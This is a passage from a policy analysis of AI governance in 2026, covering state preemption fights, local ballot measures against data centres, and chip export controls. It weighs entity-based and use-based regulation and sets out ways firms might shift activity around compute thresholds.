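Fiefia defends the states as "laboratories of democracy" that can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on, and would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but keep state authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Even a temporary freeze worries Fiefia, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. Butler argued that if the federal law were strong enough, courts could settle the remaining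 direct conflicts under ordinary principles. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress for federal safety rules and for a ban on preempting state ones, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

The burden of a patchwork of state rules depends on whether a developer can follow all of them at once. A developer can meet both the three-day and thirty-day reporting deadlines by filing one report within three days, but it cannot comply with both states if one requires it to keep information that the other requires it to delete. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are closely modelled on one another, so the argument that state rules conflict is weaker for them than for rules on privacy or age checks. A federal minimum standard would not resolve a conflict between two states with stricter rules.

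Bullock, who works on AI safety policy, thinks both sides have a point. Illinois will require audits, but companies will choose and pay their auditors, which rewards auditors for being lenient. The state lacks the staff to run a complex licensing scheme for auditors, while the Commerce Department could build one. But states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so broad federal preemption could freeze the rules of 2026 in place as the risks grow. Bullock therefore favours limiting preemption to subjects that the federal law regulates.

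### Data centres on the ballot

The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 would have overridden many state AI laws but not zoning powers, including decisions about where AI infrastructure goes (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). States and towns could therefore still have refused data centres even if the administration had got everything it wanted on AI laws.

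New York has gone furthest, with a one-year pause on state environmental permits for sites of 50 MW or more. Maine's legislature passed a statewide pause in 2026, but the governor vetoed it. Oregon has paused certain permits for new and expanded data centres. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has called for an immediate moratorium, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

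On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 results favoured limits, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), published after officials had counted every measure. Other totals differ partly because their scope differs. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gave a total of 45 the morning after the vote, when five places had not reported any results. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) reports that Ballotpedia counted at least 50 for the whole of 2026, of which voters had decided 47. In all these reports, the only result against limits was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters declined to add a review step for large industrial projects.

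Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) describes the winning measures as bans or halts to construction, which overstates what many of them do. Some places, including Urbana and Hubbard in Ohio, did adopt bans. But the most common measure, especially in the Midwest, was a cap on electrical demand, typically 25 MW. Others set a short moratorium or required voters' consent for large projects. State law also often protects projects that are already approved.

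A 25 MW cap rules out the largest campuses but still allows frontier-scale training as the states define it. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 25 MW would power about 18,000 H100s. Running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, these chips would take a little over five months to perform 10^26 operations, enough to make their owner a frontier developer under California's law.

One Kansas measure instead bases its limit on water use. It places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons a day, and only another public vote can lift the ban, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). A developer could avoid the ban by installing a cooling system that uses less water. That would relieve the local water supply, but the system might use more electricity.

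These votes look more like a separate movement that limits AI as a side effect than like regime shifting by people who failed to get AI safety laws from Congress. They could look like regime shifting because more than half the measures began with citizens' petitions, and Butler thinks voters increasingly see AI, surveillance and data centres as connected. But campaigners in these places mostly talked about electricity bills, water, noise and land, and they would have had the same complaints if Congress had passed a strict AI safety law. Local opposition also predates the fight over the executive order. Evidence of regime shifting would be campaigners or donors who moved from AI safety to these local campaigns after a federal bill stalled.

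### Power and siting as limits on computing

No AI statute in force in the United States caps the amount of computing a company may use, so refusing a single building permit for a data center restricts computing more directly than all the state AI laws combined.

It is much harder to say how much computing local opposition has prevented. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, found that opponents blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion between March and June 2025. In the second period, they blocked eight projects and delayed nine, according to Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025). These figures are more than a year old, and the dollar totals count delayed projects the same as blocked ones. For example, more than a sixth of the $98 billion was one $17 billion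 development near Atlanta, which went on hold when the county imposed a 180-day moratorium.

The researchers worked from news reports, legal filings and social media during a construction boom, so a rise in blocked projects might simply reflect more proposals and more press coverage. To work out how much capacity was lost to opposition, they would need to know each project's planned megawatts, when it would have opened otherwise, and whether its owner built elsewhere.

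Prices would be better evidence that siting limits bind. National Law Review cites early market commentary that existing data centres and fully approved sites are becoming more valuable. Buyers would pay little extra for approved sites if new approvals were easy to get, so this premium is roughly the shadow price of the siting rules. But approved sites usually also have a power connection, so the premium could come from the grid connection queue instead. New York's queue, for example, would probably have delayed many projects even without the governor's pause.

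Federal lawmakers may ease both constraints. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and have the federal energy regulator protect households from costs that data centres add to the grid (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)). Protecting households from higher electricity bills would address one of the main complaints behind the local measures.

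Present evidence suggests that the difficulty of finding sites and power for data centers limits American computing more than American AI laws do, but it is unclear whether it limits computing more than the supply of chips or money. For a Chinese lab, export controls on chips matter far more than any local decision in the United States.

### Whether projects move

A company that cannot build a data centre in one town can look for land in another. This is easiest when the data centre will train models, because it needs power and good network links but does not have to be near users. Companies have less choice about where to put sites that handle payments for banks or answer users' requests, because distance adds delay.

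Measured across the whole computing industry, a project that moves from one county to another is 100 percent leakage. The first county may still consider its rule a success, since the noise, water use and new power lines went with the project. A local limit can therefore achieve everything its voters wanted without reducing AI development. Local limits would start to reduce it if so many places adopted them that developers ran out of good alternatives, just as leakage from carbon pricing falls when more countries join.

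Amsterdam and Dublin restricted data centres earlier than most places. Amsterdam and a neighbouring municipality stopped approving new ones for about a year in 2019, and Ireland's grid operator largely stopped offering them new connections around Dublin from about 2021. Developers kept building elsewhere in Europe, but that alone does not show that the restrictions moved them. Both cities were short of grid capacity, which was one reason for the restrictions, so developers would probably have looked elsewhere anyway, and demand was growing across the continent. The best evidence would be projects that a company withdrew from one of the two cities and then built elsewhere, at about the same size and for the same customers.

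A Dutch case shows avoidance more directly. The developer kept the project in the same place but split it into three towers, each below the size limit, and the authorities approved it. Developers could avoid New York's threshold in the same way if officials treated neighbouring applications separately. Three applications for 49 MW each would total 147 MW, almost three times the threshold. The November cloud rule deals with this problem for chips by counting linked data centres together. A siting rule could similarly count buildings together if they share an owner, a grid connection or a customer.

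The American ballot results are too lopsided to make a good test. Researchers would ideally compare towns that narrowly adopted a limit with towns that narrowly rejected one, because the two groups should otherwise be alike. But 40 of 41 results went the same way, with 77 percent of voters overall favouring limits. Researchers can instead compare these towns with neighbours that held no vote. If applications in the neighbouring towns rise soon after November, and come from companies that had been looking at the restricted ones, displacement is the likely explanation. This comparison will require a year or two of permit records.

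### Statutes, rules, letters and contracts

The form of a rule affects how quickly it starts, whom it reaches and how easily someone can challenge it.

| Form | Speed | Reach | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal statute | Slow; frontier bills drafted in June had not passed by December | The whole country, and sometimes foreign firms | Constitutional lawsuit, or a new act |
| State statute | Faster; Minnesota's governor signed its ban in May and it began in August | Anyone who does business in the state | Lawsuit, or federal preemption |
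| Local ballot measure | One election | One town or county, usually new projects only | Lawsuit under state law; sometimes only another vote |
| Agency rule | Months or years | Everyone within the agency's legal powers | Usually comments and court review; much less for export rules |
| Letter to one company | Hours | The company and its customers | Difficult before the damage is done |
| Contract | As fast as the parties agree | The parties, and often their customers | Renegotiate, sue or find another supplier |

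Limits that take effect quickly tend to be harder to challenge. The FTC has worked on its statement for a year since the executive order, partly because it asked for comments, and opponents have used the time to attack it. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic took effect the same day, and the government lifted it before any court had considered it. Bullock criticises that letter for giving the company no due process, even if the security concern was real.

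The July version of the FRONTIER Act would try to let the government act as quickly as it can by letter, while adding some of the protections of a statute. The commerce secretary could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including its use inside the company. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. This would be the only way a federal official could restrict a model on these grounds, so the bill would also limit the government's power to send another letter like the one in June. Three weeks without a model can still be costly, and a 45-day order could cause such losses before the hearing ends.

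A contract can impose limits that no legislature has adopted. Nvidia's conditions for foreign data centres and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon are two examples. Anthropic barred the military from using its Claude Gov model for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. The president then told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and the defence secretary ordered officials to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to keep military contractors from doing business with it.

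According to Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California*, a federal court in California ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. In a separate pending case, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label. A supplier's terms therefore bind only as long as the supplier can afford to lose the customer. The customer can also buy a rival's model, so a limit on military use in one company's contract is much easier to get around than a statute that covers every supplier.

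## One chokepoint, several layers or rules on the developer

Nearly every limit described so far could be avoided somehow, so anyone designing a new one has to guess where activity will move next. Advocates of chip controls expect some leakage but think the controls are still worth having. Others would set limits at several layers at once, impose duties on the largest developers regardless of what they build, or regulate only what people do with AI.

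### Controlling the chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), by nineteen researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and other institutions, made the fullest early case for an upstream limit. It argued that computing power is easier to regulate than the other things a developer needs, such as data, algorithms and talent. Large AI data centres are hard to hide, and officials can count chips and measure their speed. A chip's owner can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Very few companies make the best chips, and controls on those chips would leave most computing unaffected, since data centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.

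Sastry and colleagues warned that "squeezing one part of the supply chain puts pressure on other parts". Buyers were already smuggling and renting chips, and the researchers expected them to use larger numbers of weaker chips and eventually to build a supply chain without American parts. DeepSeek's plan to install 160,000 Huawei processors fits that prediction. Sastry and colleagues also thought that chip controls might do more to delay the spread of a capability than to prevent it, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power it requires. Governments would need to use the delay to prepare defences.

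Feith (2026), a current defender of export controls, told a Senate committee in June that computing was China's "principal chokepoint" (*AI and the American Dream*). Feith's best example is extreme-ultraviolet lithography, where American and Dutch officials have worked together since 2019 to keep the machines out of China. By the estimates Feith cites, Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and the gap could reach 17 times in 2027. To the objection that controls push China to make its own chips, Feith replied that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable controls. That is good evidence that Beijing wants self-reliance anyway, but the controls may still add to that push, since they give Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

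Chips are scarce outside China too. In May 2026, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that chip manufacturing was becoming a binding constraint on how fast AI companies could add computing. While the factories are full, a buyer who loses an order cannot easily place it elsewhere, so leakage should be lower than if there were spare capacity.

CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, is a warning about how such controls develop. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), its controls grew over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged defection, and the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. American chip rules have also expanded, from sales to China in 2022 to foreign subsidiaries, foundries and rented computing, so a policy of controlling one chokepoint has in practice become one of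 controlling several. Feith asked the Senate for six more bills, covering chip sales, smuggling, remote access, chipmaking machines, distillation and the equipment in subsidised American factories.

Defenders answer that a limit can be useful even if some people evade it. One expert quoted by The Cipher Brief said the goal should be "making evasion costly, risky, and limited in scale". By that standard, the high price of smuggled servers in China counts as a success. But every addition to the rules also burdens allies, whose cooperation the controls depend on.

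### Limits at several layers

The Chatham House comment *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) predicts that people will get round any single point of control. It recommends combining compute thresholds for training, checks on who accesses frontier systems through the cloud, and limits on the type and number of queries people can send to finished models. It argues that getting round all of these is "significantly harder and more resource intensive than just one or two".

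The comment gives no estimate of those costs, and the claim holds only if an evader has to get round every check. Suppose it costs a lab 4 units to get round the cloud check, 3 to get round the training threshold and 2 to get round the limits on model access. A lab that trains a large model on rented chips has to get round both the cloud check and the threshold, which costs 7. If it can get the same capability by distilling an American model, the cost is only 2. The limit on model access is still worth having, because without it distillation would cost the lab nothing extra. But the protection depends on the cheapest route, so the best place for another layer is wherever the closest substitute is. The conditional substitution principle in Ansari's *Beyond Training* has a similar implication for training and inference.

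The checks also need to fail independently. If three independent checks each have a 30 percent chance of exposing a front company, the company gets past all three about 34 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a single check. But if all three rely on the same ownership records, one good forgery may defeat them all, and the company's chance of getting through stays near 70 percent.

Chatham House does not discuss the cost to lawful users, which can grow faster than the benefit. Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, of whom ten are fronts, and each check wrongly stops 2 percent of the others:

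| | Fronts caught | Lawful customers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 3 | 200 |
| Three independent checks | 6 or 7 | 590 |

The extra checks roughly double the number of front companies caught and almost triple the number of lawful customers stopped. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was far more extreme because it cut off every user. The Institute for Law & AI adds that detailed tracking of cloud customers could expose their training methods, and that officials could abuse the power to cut companies off.

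The best reply is to check only very large customers. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from any controls, which would spare nearly all lawful users. But the exemption would also cover an evader who needs only a few hundred chips or a few thousand good answers from a stronger model.

Chatham House's proposal also depends on alliances. If each country writes its own rules, Chatham House expects evasion through the gaps between those rules. It advises other countries against relying on Washington to maintain the controls because American policy has changed so often.

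### Rules on the largest developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) expect AI methods to change much faster than the list of companies at the frontier, so they would attach duties to the company. They cite California's SB 1047, a bill for models above 10^26 FLOP that was vetoed in September 2024, as a rule that missed its target. That month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but was almost certainly below the threshold.

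Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. They draw a comparison with banking, where regulators supervise the bank itself because its failures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because the manufacturer's actions seldom make it riskier once it has shipped.

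A rule on the company can also cover dangers that do not come from any one model, such as a spy stealing an important algorithm or an employee sabotaging safety systems. The company can report at regular intervals and whenever it makes a major decision, so nobody has to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that a rule triggered by dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for them. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, similarly favours policy aimed at the companies building AI and at whoever controls data, computing and models.

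California's SB 53, signed two months after the Carnegie paper appeared, is close to a compromise the paper describes. A large training run brings a developer under the law, but some duties cover the company's wider conduct, including internal use.

A developer might try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting into three companies that each spend $400 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that American law already has ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. Rules of this kind can still be politically hard to keep. According to Feith, the Commerce Department wrote a rule in 2025 extending export restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by a restricted one, and the administration shelved it after Beijing threatened retaliation. A common-control rule also would not cover researchers who leave to start an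 independent lab with $300 million, even if they know all their old employer's methods.

New companies with a lot of money are easier to cover. A start-up that plans to spend $2 billion would have duties in its first year under the Carnegie text, whereas California's revenue test would give it fewer duties until it had large sales. A newcomer that spends little would not be covered. The Institute for Law & AI warns that when entry is easy, rules that bind only incumbents may shift activity to less scrupulous providers. This risk matters less at the frontier, where entry is expensive, than for models a year or two behind.

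Open weights are the hardest case because a covered developer keeps its duties after publishing a model but cannot monitor or recall the copies. Someone who downloads and modifies the model has duties under the Carnegie text only if they also spend more than $1 billion. Modification can cost far less than that. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics processor and $200.

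Ball and Ramakrishnan concede most of this objection. If dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, they write, "we do not have any very good answer". They favour heavy spending to make critical infrastructure harder to attack, because strict limits on possessing models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They argue that rules on large developers would still be necessary, because the most advanced models would bring risks of their own.

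### Rules on use

A rule on use applies however a developer made the model, so a shift from training to inference, or from one developer to another, does not weaken it. An essay in Tech Policy Press gives the example of HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which predates the widespread use of algorithms in medicine but still protects patient data that AI tools handle. The venture capital firm a16z argues that lawmakers should regulate how people use AI because rules on building it would hurt start-ups competing with larger companies. The firm has a stake in the answer because it invests in AI start-ups. Testing before release also has limits because, as an essay in Fortune (2026) points out, a regulator cannot predict what a system will do with a tool that does not exist yet.

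But the law may not reach the most harmful users, because a court needs a defendant it can identify and punish, and an attacker may be anonymous or work for a hostile government. Sastry and colleagues add that a single copy of a model can run on relatively little computing power, so officials will struggle to find every place where someone is using it. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that users can't be expected to detect a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training. And if the law puts weak safety duties only on the companies that deploy AI, developers may do less safety work, as in Laufer and colleagues' model.

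Rules on use can also burden many harmless users. Texas's HB 1709, a bill legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a business might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad.

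One way to deal with users whom AI law cannot reach is to regulate the other things they need. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that online marketplaces could verify who is buying certain chemicals and laboratory equipment. Someone who asks an unregulated model how to make a weapon would still have to get the ingredients. Such checks do little against a cyberattack, which may require only a computer.

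Graylin and Rosenwasser combine open access abroad with regulation at home. They argue for rules on use, but also look favourably on government review before release. They think foreign customers who see Washington cut off access overnight will look for other suppliers, and note that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Alibaba's Qwen. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that locking others out is against America's interests, and advises other countries to make sure their businesses can switch to non-American models.

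This argument is strong for ordinary customers, though Qwen's price and open weights may explain its adoption just as well as fear of American controls does. It is weaker for attackers. Graylin and Rosenwasser accept that a model with strong hacking abilities could help an attacker if its safeguards failed. With a hosted model, the developer can at least improve the safeguards and close individual accounts. Graylin and Rosenwasser also treat the narrowing gap between Chinese and American models as evidence against chip controls, but China's shortage of computing suggests that those controls still bind. They therefore make a better case against blocking foreign access to models than against restricting chips.

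### One firm under all four designs

Suppose a Shanghai company spends $60 million a year on AI research and development. It rents 700 H100s at a large Malaysian data centre and trains a model with 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilisation. The training run uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP over about five and a half months, and the company then publishes the weights.

| Design | Duties on the firm | Duties on others |
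|---|---|---|
| Chip controls only | None for renting | A seller needs a licence to ship the firm advanced chips |
| Several layers | None for training below 10^25 FLOP; must tell providers who owns it | The data centre checks its ownership, as would any American company whose models it uses |
| Large developers | None | None |
| Use | None for publishing the weights; some if it offers its own service | Companies that use the model in regulated work, such as lending or medicine |

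Small changes in the firm's circumstances would alter which rules apply. With 800 H100s, the firm would exceed the limit in the November 2026 data centre control, and the data centre or its chip supplier would need a licence. The firm could stay under that limit by renting 400 at each of two unlinked sites. About six more weeks of training on its original 700 chips would take the model to the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The Carnegie rule would cover the firm if it belonged to a group that spent more than $1 billion on AI and American courts had jurisdiction over the group.

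European law adds some duties below the threshold. A developer that puts an open-weight model on the EU market can avoid most documentation duties, but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The European Commission could also designate the model as a systemic risk if its capabilities matched those of the most advanced models.

None of the four designs, as applied here, makes the firm test its model for dangerous capabilities before publishing the weights. This matters more if the model is far more capable than 8 × 10^24 FLOP suggests, as it could be with distillation and heavy use of inference. A duty to test before publishing weights, whatever the training compute, would close this gap in principle, but a government could enforce it only against developers with staff, assets or customers within its reach.

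### Features that slow displacement

A fixed review date makes workarounds less profitable, because a firm has less reason to spend money exploiting a gap it expects officials to close within a year. Sastry and colleagues recommend a review at least annually to check whether thresholds are still right and whether the rule is achieving its purpose. US law already requires a review every two years of the list of dangerous germs and toxins that laboratories must register.

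Officials also need the power to change a threshold and a clear idea of which way to move it. A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models should rise as training runs grow, while one meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger should fall as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given capability fell to a third in a year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP that followed the decline would drop to 3.3 × 10^24 and cover the Shanghai firm's next model, even if the firm used no more computing. Ansari notes in the paper on hardware that the EU's AI Act allows updates but has no automatic formula. A spending threshold would probably need fewer updates, since companies' budgets change more slowly than their methods.

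End-use tests regulate what someone does with a chip or model, so the duty still applies if they obtain it by a different route. These tests are hard to enforce because regulators must find out how the chip or model is being used. Ansari reports that software identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signals such as power consumption and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested such software on customers who disguise their work, and its accuracy falls when customers divide training between providers.

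Shared reporting helps detect training runs that are split among cloud providers. If a lab spread a run the size of DeepSeek's V3 evenly over ten providers, each would supply fewer than 280,000 chip-hours. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to count each customer's chip-hours and give a warning at set fractions of a threshold. An agency would have to add up the counts across companies, and agencies in different countries would have to exchange them.

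Some of the records may soon exist. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). American officials will have the licence files and monthly reports that the November rule requires. If the two governments compared their records, they could look for chips that left a seller but never appeared in a data centre. A shared database would attract spies and thieves, so it should hold only the details needed for the comparison, such as the owner, location and number of chips. It should leave out customers' code and data.
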